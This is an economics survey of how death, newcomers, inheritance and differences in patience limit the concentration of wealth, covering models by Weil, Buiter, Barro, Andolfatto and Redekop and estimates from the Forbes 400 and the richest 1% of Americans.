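### Why no type disappears

Economists wanted to study how asset prices behave when investors have different preferences. But if investors never die, the type whose wealth grows fastest on average eventually owns everything, and prices then behave as if all investors were the same. *Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2010) used Blanchard's assumptions to solve this problem.

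In Gârleanu and Panageas's economy, two types of people have the same discount rate but differ in how much they dislike risk and how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. People buy annuities and die at a rate of 2% a year, which Gârleanu and Panageas chose to match the American birth rate plus net immigration. Newcomers of both types have no savings and the same expected earnings.

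These newcomers prevent either type from disappearing. As a type's share of consumption approaches zero, so does the amount it can still lose, but newcomers keep adding to it at a rate that stays above zero, so its share must start to rise again. Less risk-averse people hold more stocks, so an unexpected rise in output increases their share of total consumption, and an unexpected fall reduces it. The two types' shares keep fluctuating, and so does the reward that investors demand for taking risk.

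This argument does not require the types to differ in risk aversion, so it applies equally to patient and impatient savers. But it does not guarantee that a type owns any of the economy's houses, shares and machines, because a type can survive on the wages of its newcomers. In the table, for example, a majority of 99% keeps 36% of total wealth at a death rate of 2%, yet it owns no capital on balance and is in debt. Bouché and Pakhnin prove that when newcomers arrive in an economy where nobody dies, either the Ramsey outcome or shared ownership of capital can follow.

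### Fitting the model to American wealth

In *The distribution of wealth and the marginal propensity to consume*, Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues (2017) asked how much patience would have to vary among households to produce US wealth inequality. Their households have a 0.625% chance of dying each quarter, so the average working life is 40 years. Survivors receive the wealth of those who die, in proportion to what they already own, which has the same effect as an annuity. Wages change unpredictably, sometimes temporarily and sometimes permanently, and households can't borrow.

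When all households were equally patient, the richest 1% held about 10% of the wealth, compared with about a third in the Survey of Consumer Finances, an American survey of household wealth. The Gini coefficient for wealth was about 0.5, roughly the same as for long-run income, compared with about 0.8 in the survey. Luck in earnings could therefore explain only part of the inequality in wealth.

Carroll and colleagues then spread households evenly over a range of discount rates. They chose the range that best reproduced the shares of wealth held by the richest 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of households, which was about 2.7% to 8% a year. With this range, the simulated wealth distribution was close to the real one. It also matched the shares of the richest 10% and 1% reasonably well, though they had not used those shares to choose the range.

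Mortality keeps this economy stable, because at an interest rate of about 4% a year the most patient households would accumulate wealth without limit if they never died. Carroll and colleagues confirm that even these households satisfy the condition that r must be below ρ + p, in a version adjusted for uncertain wages. With the reported parameters they satisfy it only narrowly, so a slightly lower death rate could change the wealth distribution considerably if nothing else adjusted.

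Carroll and colleagues chose the discount rates to fit the distribution of wealth, so the good fit cannot confirm that the estimated range measures differences in patience. They treat the discount rate as a stand-in for other differences between households, including age, expected wage growth, investment opportunities, taxes and attitudes to risk. The range also depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people spend more. When marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of spending, the range needed to fit the distribution is a bit more than twice as wide.

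They repeated the exercise with households that have realistic life cycles. The fit improved slightly, but it required a spread of discount rates almost three times as wide, from near zero to about 15% a year. This agrees with Hendricks, who found that small differences in patience have little effect on people who must save for retirement. The first exercise therefore needed only a modest spread partly because it left out retirement.

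### Real death rates rise with age

The perpetual-youth model assumes a constant death rate, but old people are much more likely to die than young ones. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz distinguished deaths caused by chance from those caused by increasing weakness, and a constant death rate accounts only for the first kind.

In *A Life-Cycle Overlapping-Generations Model of the Small Open Economy*, Heijdra and Romp (2005) fitted several patterns of mortality to projected survival rates for Americans born in 2001. The best-fitting constant death rate was 0.7% a year, at which almost half of them would live to 100. A simple model with a low, constant death rate until about age 61 and a steadily rising one afterwards fitted much better. Gompertz's formula, as later amended, fitted best. In it, the death rate rises ever faster with age.

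Heijdra and Romp then calculated how people would save under each pattern. Annuity companies pay more to older customers, because the extra interest equals the death rate at the customer's current age. The extra interest again cancels the effect of uncertain survival, and spending still grows at r − ρ throughout life. But people spend a rising fraction of their wealth as they age, since they have fewer years left to pay for. Under a constant death rate, a patient person's savings rise throughout life. With realistic death rates, they rise until middle age and then fall, even though the model's workers never retire and earn the same wage at every age. The oldest people have almost no savings left, but annuity rates at their age are so high that they can still spend a lot.

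Realistic mortality also removes the Pareto tail. In the example with an exponent of 2, a 1% saver needs 230 years to accumulate total wealth of 10h. With an adult life of at most 90 years, the same saver could reach only 2.5h at the same interest rate. Explaining very large fortunes would require much higher returns or some way for wealth to outlast its owner.

The threshold disappears as well, because nobody lives long enough for wealth to grow without limit. Suppose the interest rate is 4% and people have a 1% discount rate. If they die at a constant rate of 2% a year, they live for 50 years on average, and their average wealth has no upper limit. If they all live for exactly 50 years, their savings average only about seven years' wages. The difference comes entirely from the few people who, under a constant death rate, go on saving for centuries.

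A constant death rate may still be reasonable for owners that do not age. Heijdra and Romp note that Blanchard thought it might suit family dynasties better than individuals, with p as the yearly chance that a family line dies out.

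## Arrival: why newcomers matter more than deaths

In the perpetual-youth model, as many people enter each year as die, so the death rate p determines both how quickly existing fortunes end and how many newcomers arrive with nothing but their future wages. We can separate these effects by letting newcomers arrive in an economy where nobody dies.

### Undying families joined by strangers

Weil (1989), in *Overlapping Families of Infinitely-Lived Agents*, modelled an economy in which each family lasts forever and new families keep entering. The new families are unlinked, meaning that no existing owner plans to provide for them. An immigrant who arrives without money or relatives is an example. A newcomer is linked if an existing owner does plan to provide for it, as parents do when they save to leave a child a bequest.

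Suppose newcomers enter at an arrival rate of n, measured relative to the existing population, and each type's share of the newcomers equals its share of the population. Under logarithmic utility, each type then settles at

average total wealth = h × n/(n + ρ − r).

This is the perpetual-youth formula with n in place of p, because in both economies newcomers bring only their human wealth, h, which pulls the average back towards h. If r and n are both 2%, savers with a 1% discount rate have average wealth of 2h, the same multiple as at a death rate of 2%.

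In the perpetual-youth model, an individual patient saver's wealth grows at 1% a year until the saver dies, and then the holding ends. In Weil's economy, where nobody dies, it grows at 1% a year forever. The combined wealth of the patient type grows at 2% a year there because its numbers grow at 2%. Each lineage's share of that wealth therefore falls by 1% a year and halves every 69 years, even though no patient saver gets poorer.

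After 300 years, the population is about 400 times as large, and the original members make up 0.25% of it. If the patient original members started with h each, they now have 20h each, but together they hold only about 2.5% of their type's wealth. They are still the richest of their type, and no patient newcomer will ever overtake them.

Dilution requires r to be below ρ + n. If r is higher, the wealth of existing lineages grows faster than the population, and newcomers cannot keep up. In a closed economy where everyone has the same discount rate, r stays below this limit automatically. Suppose again that a third of national income goes to owners of capital and that capital does not wear out. The capital stock is then worth half as much as everyone's human wealth, since it earns half as much income, so average total wealth is 1.5h. Putting this into the formula gives

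r = ρ + n/3.

With a 1% discount rate and an arrival rate of 3%, for example, the interest rate is 2%.

That example also illustrates two of Weil's findings, that markets can produce an inefficient outcome and that asset bubbles can last. Capital earns 2% a year, but the economy has to add 3% to the capital stock every year just to equip the newcomers, so everyone could consume more if the economy held less capital. A worthless asset can also keep a positive price. Its owners need the price to rise by 2% a year, and total income grows by 3%, so there are always newcomers who can afford to buy it. Neither can happen with a fixed number of savers who never die and constant productivity, because the economy then stops growing while the interest rate stays above zero. Weil concluded that economists were wrong to treat models with infinite lives as if they had a single representative saver.

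### Deaths without newcomers

An economy's birth and death rates can also differ. If everyone has the same death rate and buys annuities, deaths remove the same fraction of a type's wealth as of its members, so deaths do not change the average wealth of the living. The birth rate then replaces p or n in both places in the formula for average total wealth. The death rate affects the average only indirectly, because people who may die value their future wages less.

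The table shows what happens in the long run if half the people have a discount rate of 1%, half have a rate of 4%, and everyone can borrow freely.

| Deaths per year | Newcomers per year | Interest rate | Patient type's share of total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| 0% | 2% | 2.2% | 82% |
| 2% | 2% | 2.4% | 86% |

Deaths alone do not prevent the Ramsey outcome. Without newcomers, the population shrinks by 2% a year, but annuities pass the savings of the dead to the survivors, so the wealth of the patient outgrows that of the impatient exactly as it would if nobody died. With newcomers, deaths slightly increase the patient type's share of wealth by raising the interest rate, which favours those who save the most.

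### The same question in the theory of government debt

Economists separated the effects of births and deaths while studying government debt. Debt is neutral if the economy is the same whether the government taxes people now or borrows and taxes them later. Blanchard had shown that debt is not neutral in the perpetual-youth model, where people may die before the later taxes fall due. Weil then found that debt is also not neutral when families never die out but new ones keep arriving.

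Buiter reconsidered the conditions for debt neutrality in *Death, Birth, Productivity Growth and Debt Neutrality* (1988). An earlier version, *Death, Population Growth, Productivity Growth and Debt Neutrality* (1986), combines Blanchard's and Weil's models and proves that debt is neutral if and only if the birth rate, which is the sum of the population growth rate and the death rate, is zero.

Suppose the government borrows £1 million to give 1,000 people a tax cut of £1,000 each. A year later it repays the loan with 2% interest by taxing everyone then alive equally. People save the whole tax cut, and they put it into annuities if they might die during the year.

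| During the year | Taxpayers | Tax per person | Value of the saved tax cut | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies or arrives | 1,000 | £1,020 | £1,020 | £0 |
| 20 people die | 980 | £1,041 | £1,041 | £0 |
| 20 people arrive | 1,020 | £1,000 | £1,020 | £20 |
| 20 die and 20 arrive | 1,000 | £1,020 | £1,041 | £21 |

Suppose a government borrows to cut taxes now and raises them later to cover the debt. If people die and nobody replaces them, each survivor owes more tax, but each survivor's annuity income rises by the same amount. Newcomers, however, pay part of the later tax without having received the cut, so the original taxpayers are richer and can spend more. Blanchard assumed a constant population, in which births match deaths, and the tax cut is not neutral in his model because of the births.

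Buiter's survey *Debt Neutrality, Redistribution and Consumer Heterogeneity* (1988) adds that differences in death rates break debt neutrality even with no births. People with a high death rate are less likely to be alive when delayed taxes fall due, so the delay benefits them, and they spend a larger share of the gain than others would. Differences in patience alone do not break neutrality, because delaying taxes doesn't move money from patient to impatient people.

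Buiter calculates that, in an economy that starts with no births or deaths, a small increase in either rate reduces capital per worker by the same amount. But a higher birth rate reduces consumption per person more than a higher death rate does, because the economy has to provide the newcomers with capital.

### Who owns the capital when newcomers keep arriving

Weil's and Buiter's results do not show how arrivals divide capital between patient and impatient types. Bouché and Pakhnin show this for their economy, in which savers never die and newcomers are not linked to them. The economy is in a stationary equilibrium if capital, output and consumption per person stay constant while the population grows.

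Bouché and Pakhnin prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists under two conditions. Utility must be isoelastic, as logarithmic utility is, meaning that each doubling of spending reduces marginal utility by the same proportion. Capital and labour must also be substitutes in production, so that firms can readily use one in place of the other.

With logarithmic utility, substitution between capital and labour affects how many interest rates can equate the savings people want with the capital they must hold. When nobody dies, the ratio of capital to human wealth equals the ratio of capital income to wages. A higher interest rate makes people want more savings relative to their human wealth. If firms can easily substitute between capital and labour, a higher rate does not increase capital's share of income, so desired savings and capital can match at only one rate. If firms cannot, capital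 receives a larger share of income when it is scarce. Both desired savings and the capital people must hold then rise with the interest rate, relative to human wealth, and they might match at several rates.

The equilibrium takes one of two forms: the Ramsey outcome, or shared ownership, in which at least one less patient type also owns capital.

Suppose that people can't borrow against future wages. Because wages are constant, newcomers save if the interest rate r is above their own discount rate. Those whose discount rate is above r would like to borrow but can't, so they spend their whole wage and never own anything. Whether anyone besides the most patient group owns wealth in equilibrium therefore depends on whether r is above the second-lowest discount rate.

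We can calculate where r settles for logarithmic savers when a third of income goes to capital. If s is the fraction of newcomers who belong to the most patient type, and nobody else saves,

r = lowest discount rate + n/(1 + 2s).

If half of newcomers have a 1% discount rate, r is 1% + n/2. If only one in a hundred does, r is almost 1% + n, because a few patient savers have to hold the entire capital stock and each needs a stronger incentive to do so.

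If savers have discount rates of 1% and 4%, both types own capital only when newcomers arrive very rapidly. For the interest rate to reach 4%, n must reach 6% if half of newcomers are patient, or just over 3% if 1% of them are. A population that grows by 3% a year doubles every 23 years. At slower rates of growth, the patient type owns all the capital even though newcomers keep arriving. The required arrival rate is lower when the types differ less in patience. If the discount rates are 1% and 1.5% and the types are equally common, both own capital as soon as n exceeds 1%. The required arrival rate is also half as high if marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of spending.

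Ownership can also be shared without newcomers. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), everyone in a fixed group of people who never die holds capital, because their discount rates are not constant and they take one another's saving into account.

### Public debt, taxes and subsidies

Bouché and Pakhnin also show that public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first form to the second. In the logarithmic example, all three work by raising the return savers receive.

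Suppose that half of newcomers have a discount rate of 1% and half have a rate of 1.8%, and that the arrival rate is 1.5%. The interest rate is then 1.75%, just too low for the less patient half to save. It would reach 1.8% under any of these policies:

- a 12.5% tax on wages, if the government spends the revenue in ways that do not affect private saving;
- public debt worth about 2.4 years of national income, with a tax on wages covering whatever part of the interest new borrowing does not;
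- a subsidy that adds 9% to the income from capital, also paid for by a tax on wages.

If any of the policies were slightly stronger, the less patient half would own some capital, though at first very little. The tax leaves newcomers with less to save from, and debt gives savers something other than capital to hold. Both reduce the capital stock, by about 4% in this example. The subsidy increases it by about 9%.

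None of these policies can raise the return above the lowest discount rate plus n, which is 2.5% here. Above that rate, the patient type's wealth would grow faster than the economy, and the extra saving would push the return back down. So a saver with a 4% discount rate would still own nothing, however large the debt or subsidy.

### Lineages in the Ramsey form

Even when the most patient type owns all the capital, no single lineage does. If half of newcomers have a 1% discount rate, the other half have a 4% rate and n is 1%, the interest rate is 1.5%. A patient lineage's wealth then grows at 0.5% a year while total wealth grows at 1%, so the lineage's share halves about every 139 years. The patient type keeps all the capital because new patient savers keep entering and accumulating wealth.

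But the dilution can be extremely slow. If one newcomer in a hundred is patient, each patient lineage's wealth grows at 0.98% a year, and its share takes about 3,500 years to halve. Most newcomers in this economy never save, so they do not reduce anyone's share of the capital.

### When arrivals do not dilute fortunes

Newcomers dilute old fortunes only if they keep arriving, earn wages they can save from, and are independent of existing owners.

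Suppose first that arrivals stop. The interest rate then drifts down to the lowest discount rate, the Ramsey outcome returns, and patient lineages keep their relative positions. If one patient lineage entered a century before another and grew at 1% a year in the meantime, it is 2.7 times as rich and stays so forever. That ratio would also last if arrivals continued, but both lineages' shares of the capital would keep shrinking, whereas without newcomers the shares are permanent.

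Newcomers without wages cannot reduce anyone's share of the wealth either, however patient they are, because they have nothing to save. If 1,000 people own all the wealth and another 1,000 arrive without wealth or wages, the original owners still own everything but are a smaller fraction of the population, so wealth is more unequal than before. If the newcomers receive regular grants funded by taxes on the owners, the grants can take the place of wages, as long as the newcomers can save part of them.

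Between these extremes, dilution depends on the labour share, the fraction of national income paid as wages. If everyone is equally patient, each lineage's share of wealth falls at a yearly rate equal to the arrival rate times the labour share. The table shows how long a patient lineage's share takes to halve when n is 1%. In the last two columns, the other newcomers have a 4% discount rate and cannot borrow.

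| Labour share | All newcomers patient | Half of newcomers patient | 1% of newcomers patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 100 years | 140 years | 3,500 years |
| 50% | 140 years | 210 years | 7,000 years |
| 10% | 690 years | 1,300 years | 62,000 years |
| 0% | Never | Never | Never |

Buiter's *Debt Neutrality, Professor Vickrey and Henry George's "Single Tax"* (1988) offers a close parallel from the theory of debt. It considers a government that taxes income from land instead of taxing people directly. If those now alive already own all the land, delaying the tax does not shift the burden to later generations. Newcomers expect the tax and pay less for the land, so the present owners still bear the cost. Births break debt neutrality when newcomers bring something taxable of their own, such as their wages.

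Newcomers linked to an existing owner by bequests bring wages, but the owner has already counted those wages, and the newcomers' needs, in planning for the whole family. Buiter explains that generations joined by bequests can be treated as one dynastic consumer who never dies. If such a family owns 1% of all wealth and the membership of every family grows by 1% a year, then after a century it has 2.7 times as many members and still owns 1%. The same would apply to copies of an AI system if the original provided for them.

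Generations are linked only if money passes between them, either as a bequest or as a gift from children to their parents. Parents who expect their children to be much richer than they are might prefer to leave them debts, but the law does not allow it. If no money passes in either direction, the children are unlinked newcomers, however much their parents care about them.

The birth rate therefore overstates the arrivals that dilute existing fortunes. If newcomers enter at 1% a year but four in five are linked to existing families, the effective arrival rate is about 0.2%. In a constant population where every newcomer is the heir of someone who has just died, that rate is zero, whatever the death rate.

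## Inheritance: when a death does not break up a fortune

If everyone who dies leaves everything to a single heir, no newcomers arrive to dilute the old fortunes. Death can then limit a lineage's wealth only if the heir receives less than the owner had, for instance because of taxes, or is less patient than the owner was.

### Parents who plan for their children

In 1974 the economist Robert Barro argued that a family whose parents care about their children's wellbeing acts like one person who never dies. Barro was writing about government debt, but the argument applies equally to saving. Bernheim and Bagwell (1986), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, describe its structure. Each generation's wellbeing depends on its own spending and on the wellbeing of the next generation. If u(c) is the wellbeing from spending c, and β is the weight that parents put on their children's wellbeing, the parents'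 total wellbeing is

u(c₀) + β × (children's total wellbeing) = u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + β³u(c₃) + …

Because the parents care about their children, who care about their own children in turn, the great-grandchildren get a weight of β³ even if the parents never think about them. A saver who lives forever adds up future wellbeing in the same way, with β as the discount over one generation.

The argument holds only where money passes between the generations, since otherwise the children are newcomers with no financial link to their parents. A parent who leaves a bequest can adjust its size, and the best size is the one at which the parent values the last pound equally whether they spend it or the child receives it. Ramsey's rule therefore still applies when the parent dies and the child inherits.

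A lineage can also be less patient than its members. Suppose parents discount at 1% a year within their own lives, pass their wealth to their children after 30 years, and give their children's wellbeing half the weight of their own. Halving the weight every 30 years is equivalent to discounting by another 2.3% a year, so in the long run the lineage accumulates wealth like an immortal saver with a discount rate of 3.3%.

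In Barro's model, parents value what the money does for their children. Someone who enjoys leaving £1 million for its own sake has no reason to care whether the heirs save it or spend it.

### Marriage and one big family

Barro's model treats each family as a single line from parent to child, but real children have two parents, who come from different families. Bernheim and Bagwell showed that if the model includes these links between families, it implies that even distortionary taxes have no effect, a result they considered too unrealistic for the model to be right.

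Two widows whose children have married each other might both give the couple money, and both care about the couple's wellbeing as well as their own spending. If the government takes $100 from one widow and gives it to the other, the first can give the couple $100 less and the second $100 more. Everyone then spends what they spent before, so neither widow has a reason to do anything else. The couple's siblings have in-laws too, so similar adjustments can pass from family to family.

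These networks grow quickly. If every couple has two children and everyone marries, a couple is linked to 2 other couples of its own generation through its children, 10 through its grandchildren and 42 through its great-grandchildren. Bernheim and Bagwell applied a theorem about random networks to 25 million couples, roughly the size of one generation. Counting links through grandchildren, they expected only about 1,100 couples to be outside the main network. Counting only links through children, they estimated that more than 86% of couples were inside it. Allowing for small clusters of couples linked only to each other, which their approximation misses, lowers that figure to about 80%.

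Within such a network, no government transfer changes what anyone spends, even a transfer between strangers. If people can observe one another's earnings, a tax on wages doesn't discourage work, because somebody in the network receives the revenue and people adjust their gifts in ways that eventually return it to the worker. Prices stop mattering for the same reason, since a lower wage is like a tax on the worker that goes to the employer. It would not matter whether patient or impatient people owned the capital, because gifts would undo the difference.

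Bernheim and Bagwell do not believe these conclusions, which follow from the assumptions that Barro's argument needs, so they infer that "the world is not even approximately dynastic". They suspect that most people would rather win $1,000 in a lottery than hear that a brother or sister had won it. In a truly dynastic family, siblings would be indifferent, because their parents would adjust their gifts to offset the win.

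Barro's result relies on people understanding their distant family links as well as the links to their own children, so assuming that they overlook the distant ones would not rule out the absurd results while preserving Barro's. Suppose the interest rate is zero, and the government gives every couple $10 now and takes $10 from every couple in the next generation. A couple with two married children gains $10, and the children's households lose $20 between them. To cancel the policy, the couple must count on both sets of in-laws to contribute. Those in-laws must count on the parents of their other children's spouses, and so on through the whole network.

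Universal links would also discourage the gifts that create them. If all parents in the middle generation support their children, a gift from one grandparent spreads so thinly through the network that the grandparent's own descendants hardly benefit. Each grandparent is then better off giving nothing.

This objection rules out treating a whole population as a set of undying families, but a few rich lineages could still keep their fortunes, and the Ramsey outcome needs only a few. These lineages don't have to satisfy Barro's assumptions, as long as their fortunes reach heirs who save as much as their predecessors did.

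### Heirs who inherit the money but not the patience

Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, studied an economy in which everyone faces the same death rate, p, at every age, and a descendant inherits the whole fortune. The descendant's discount rate is drawn at random, independently of the parent's, so the heir to a patient saver's fortune often saves less than the parent did.

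People in this economy do not plan for their heirs and have no annuities, so they leave whatever they happen to own when they die. At constant wages and a constant interest rate r, a person accumulates if the weight they put on next year's wellbeing relative to this year's is at least

1/((1 + r)(1 − p)).

This is approximately the same as having a discount rate below r − p. If the interest rate is 4% and the death rate is 2%, people with a discount rate below about 1.9% build up their wealth, and everyone else runs theirs down. If they live long enough, patient people stop working and live on investment income, while impatient people spend their inheritance and live on wages.

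Andolfatto and Redekop prove that if some heirs fall on each side of this threshold, wealth converges to the same long-run distribution from any starting point. A lineage that begins with a large fortune therefore has no lasting advantage, because the money eventually reaches heirs who spend it. By contrast, in the first section's economy, where nobody dies, equally patient savers kept their relative positions forever.

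The proof uses an upper limit on how much anyone can own, imposed "for purely technical reasons". But the limit matters at high interest rates. Suppose savers have discount rates of 1% or 4%, a death rate of 2% and logarithmic utility, and each heir has an even chance of being patient. At an interest rate of 3.5%, a rich patient owner's wealth grows by 0.5% a year and a rich impatient owner's shrinks by 2.5%. The losses outweigh the gains, and the wealth of lineages settles into a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.6 even without the limit. Above an interest rate of 4.5%, the gains outweigh the losses, and only the limit stops the wealth of lineages from growing indefinitely.

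The table covers the case where patience runs in families, using the same two kinds of savers. Some heirs have the same discount rate as their predecessor, and the others draw theirs at random.

| Heirs who copy their predecessor's patience | Average run of patient owners | Interest rate at which average wealth stops being finite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 years | 3.7% |
| 50% | 200 years | 3.4% |
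| 90% | 1,000 years | 3.1% |
| 100% | For ever | 3.0% |

If the state took everything at death, that limit on the interest rate would be 5%. In a closed economy the rate has to settle below the limit, because accumulation would push it down. As heirs become more like their predecessors, the limit falls towards 3%, the rate at which a patient owner who does not care about heirs just maintains a fortune. When every heir is exactly like the predecessor, the Ramsey outcome returns, in which the patient lineages own all the capital and keep their relative positions for ever, although every owner dies. Death then only raises the interest rate from 1% to 3%, and it would not raise the rate at all if owners cared about their heirs as much as themselves.

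So the random draw of each heir's patience, rather than death itself, breaks up fortunes in the model. We therefore need to know how closely heirs resemble their predecessors in patience, and we can't learn that from the model. Andolfatto and Redekop believe they could reproduce any distribution of wealth by choosing the right distribution of patience, so a good fit would be little evidence that heirs draw their patience at random.

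### What a death takes from the top

Data on large fortunes give a more direct measure of what happens when an owner dies. Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, devised a way to split the growth of a top group's share of wealth into three parts. (Formulas and figures here are from the paper's 2019 revision.) The first part is the growth of the wealth of people already in the group, relative to all wealth in the economy. The second, displacement, is the effect of people overtaking others to enter the group. The remaining part, demography, is the effect of deaths and population growth.

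Suppose that 1.5% of the group dies each year and that wealth follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5. The poorest member of the group then has a third of its average wealth. If heirs receive nothing, the next richest person replaces each member who dies, so each death on average replaces a fortune with one a third as large. The group therefore loses two thirds of 1.5%, or 1.0%, of its wealth each year.

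If heirs receive 60% of the fortune, 46% of them are still rich enough to belong to the group, and they hold 46% of what all the dead members held. People next in line fill the other places and bring in another 18%. The group therefore loses 36% of the dead members' wealth, or about 0.5% of its total wealth a year. In general, if ζ is the Pareto exponent and χ is the fraction of a fortune that reaches the heir,

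yearly loss from deaths = p × (1 − χ^ζ)/ζ.

Gomez uses 60% as a realistic value, based on an average estate tax of 40%. Dividing an estate among several heirs would lower the fraction each receives. If the population grows by 1% a year, the formulas give the following effects on the group's share of wealth.

| Fraction of a fortune that reaches the heir | Effect of deaths, % a year | Effect of population growth, % a year | Net effect, % a year |
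|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 30% | −0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| 60% | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 90% | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Even complete confiscation of estates would take only 1% of the group's share each year. For comparison, the wealth of a saver with a 1% discount rate grows three percentage points a year faster than that of a saver with a 4% rate.

### Why population growth raises the top share

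Population growth increases the share of the richest 1% because the group comes to include more people. The richest 1% of 1,000 people are ten people, and the richest 1% of 1,100 are eleven. The eleventh person's fortune raises the group's share even if no fortune has grown relative to total wealth. A particular lineage gains nothing from the extra place, and newcomers still dilute its fortune, as the previous section found. If its fortune stays the same while newcomers add 10% to total wealth, its share falls by about 9%.

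The sign of the effect of population growth also depends on how one measures the growth of existing fortunes. The table measures it relative to total wealth, which includes what newcomers accumulate. If one measures it relative to wealth per head, the growth of the fortunes is higher by the rate of population growth, and the effect of population growth is lower by the same amount. In the example, the effect falls from +0.3% to −0.7% a year. The change in the group's share is the same under either measure.

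### The Forbes 400 since 1983

Gomez applied this method to Forbes magazine's annual list of the 400 richest Americans. Because the list names its members, they can be followed over time. The group studied is a fixed fraction of American households, so it grew from 264 households in 1983 to 400 in 2017, when it owned almost 3% of all household wealth.

| Effect on the group's share, % a year | 1983–1993 | 1994–2004 | 2005–2016 | Whole period |
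|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of existing fortunes | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Displacement | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Demography | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Total growth of the share | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Demography reduced the group's share in every period, but by far less than the other two parts increased it. Errors in Forbes's estimates are unlikely to explain this. Estate tax returns show about half as much wealth as the magazine attributed to the same people, but a constant overstatement doesn't affect growth rates. Temporary errors would produce false entries and exits, and Gomez found little sign of them.

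The journal version, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023), renames displacement the "between" term and still attributes half of the recent rise in top wealth inequality to it. Its supplement gives figures for 2010 to 2017, when the American group's share grew by 3.1% a year and demography subtracted 1.4 percentage points. Most of the difference between this and the much smaller earlier estimates comes from a change of convention, since the published version compares existing fortunes with wealth per head. With population growth of 1% a year, −1.4 under the new convention corresponds to about −0.4 under the old one, close to the −0.5 in the table.

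In the supplement, population growth also accounts for −0.8 of the −1.4 and deaths for −0.9, while new households at the top, such as those of heirs, add back 0.3. The net effect of deaths and new households is therefore about −0.6% a year. With 1.6% of the group dying each year, Gomez's formula gives the same loss if roughly 60% of a fortune reaches the heir, the value assumed in the illustration. Deaths reduced the share of the richest Chinese by 0.7 points a year and did not reduce that of the richest Russians, but each group had only about 50 members in 2010.

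### Turnover among the richest

A lineage loses more of its share of wealth than the top group it belongs to. This example uses the values from the illustration and assumes that living owners' wealth grows exactly as fast as wealth per head. Each year there is a 1.5% chance that a death reduces the lineage's fortune by 40%, an average loss of 0.6%. Population growth reduces its share by another 1%. So the lineage loses 1.6% of its share a year on average, which halves it in about 43 years. Because other people fill the vacated and additional places, the top group loses only 1.2% a year, and displacement more than offsets that loss.

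To keep its share, the lineage's wealth would have to grow 1.6 percentage points a year faster than wealth per head. A saver with a 1% discount rate could manage this in an economy where other savers have a 4% rate, a gap of three points. The harder requirement is that every generation of heirs be equally patient.

Fewer than one in ten of the households on the 1983 Forbes list were still on it in 2017, according to Gomez. This is only limited evidence that fortunes broke up, because someone aged 60 in 1983 would have been 94 by 2017. About a fifth of the people on the 1982 list were still on it in 2018 or had a relative who was. The other families did not necessarily lose their money. A fortune that grew only as fast as average household wealth between 1983 and 2016 would have shrunk by more than two-thirds relative to the average fortune in the top group.

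Gomez also calculated how long a typical member of a top group stays there before dying or dropping below the threshold. The result was about 25 years with values meant to represent the American economy before 1980. It fell to about 20 years with the faster growth and greater volatility of large fortunes since then, even though wealth had become more unequal. Bigger gains and losses make fortunes more unequal but also make it easier to overtake an existing one, so rising concentration is poor evidence that the same families are accumulating more and more.

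### The richest 1%

The Forbes list covers only a few hundred households. In *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, Blanchet (2022) estimated how death and inheritance affect a much larger group, the richest 1% of American adults. Blanchet simulated the country's births and deaths since 1850 to work out who would have had living children. In the simulation, people who die leave their wealth to their spouse or, if they have none, to their children in equal parts after estate tax. The table shows how much each factor added to or subtracted from the yearly growth of the group's average wealth, after inflation.

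| Factor | 1962–1978, % a year | 1979–2019, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, newcomers and population growth | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Inheritance | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| Income and capital gains minus spending | −10.1 | −4.1 |
| Movement into and out of the group | +9.4 | +9.0 |
| Total, including marriage and divorce | −0.8 | +4.2 |

Before 1979, inheritance fully offset the loss from demography. After that, it offset about three fifths of the loss, leaving a net loss of 0.7% a year. Gomez's comparable figure for the very richest between 2010 and 2017 was twice as large, but it covers a different group and different years.

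The parts affect one another, so removing the inheritance row doesn't show what would happen without inheritance. Blanchet therefore simulated a 100% tax on estates above $100,000. The tax would end almost every large inheritance, yet in the long run it reduced the top 1%'s share of wealth by only 1.5 percentage points, from a benchmark of 37–38%, because other people would build new fortunes to replace those it had broken up. The simulation assumes that people with a given level of wealth would spend as much as before, so it leaves out any change in their behaviour once they can't leave a fortune to their children.

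The result also depends on the estimate that people move in and out of the top group very quickly. For most of the period, Blanchet inferred this movement from changes in the shape of the wealth distribution. The method assumes that spending habits stayed the same for decades, so it would overstate the movement if the rich gradually came to spend more of their wealth. However, two surveys that followed the same households over time showed similar amounts of movement, which makes a large error less likely.

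In these estimates, spending restrains the fortunes of the richest 1% much more than death does. From 1979 to 2019, the group spent 11.8% of its wealth a year, while income and capital gains added 7.7%. A patient saver with a 1% discount rate who lives on capital would spend about 1% of wealth a year if planning for an endless lineage, or 3% if facing a 2% death rate and not caring about heirs. Death's small effect on today's rich therefore doesn't show that it would have a small effect on someone this patient, because with so little spending, the losses at each death and the habits of each new heir would matter much more.

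## One undying saver among mortal generations

A family stays rich only if each new heir is patient, but an undying saver could keep the same discount rate forever. Other people would still save for retirement, which would limit how much the undying saver could own. Suppose one undying saver, with a small fortune and no wage, joins an economy in which everyone else works, retires, spends their savings and dies.

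### The entry condition

Under logarithmic utility, the undying saver's wealth grows at r − ρ, the interest rate minus the saver's discount rate. Its share of all wealth increases only if that is faster than the economy grows, which means that

r > ρ + growth rate of the economy.

If the saver's discount rate is 1% and the economy grows at 2% a year, for example, the interest rate has to be above 3%. At 2.5%, the saver would get richer by 1.5% a year forever, but its share of the economy's wealth would shrink toward zero.

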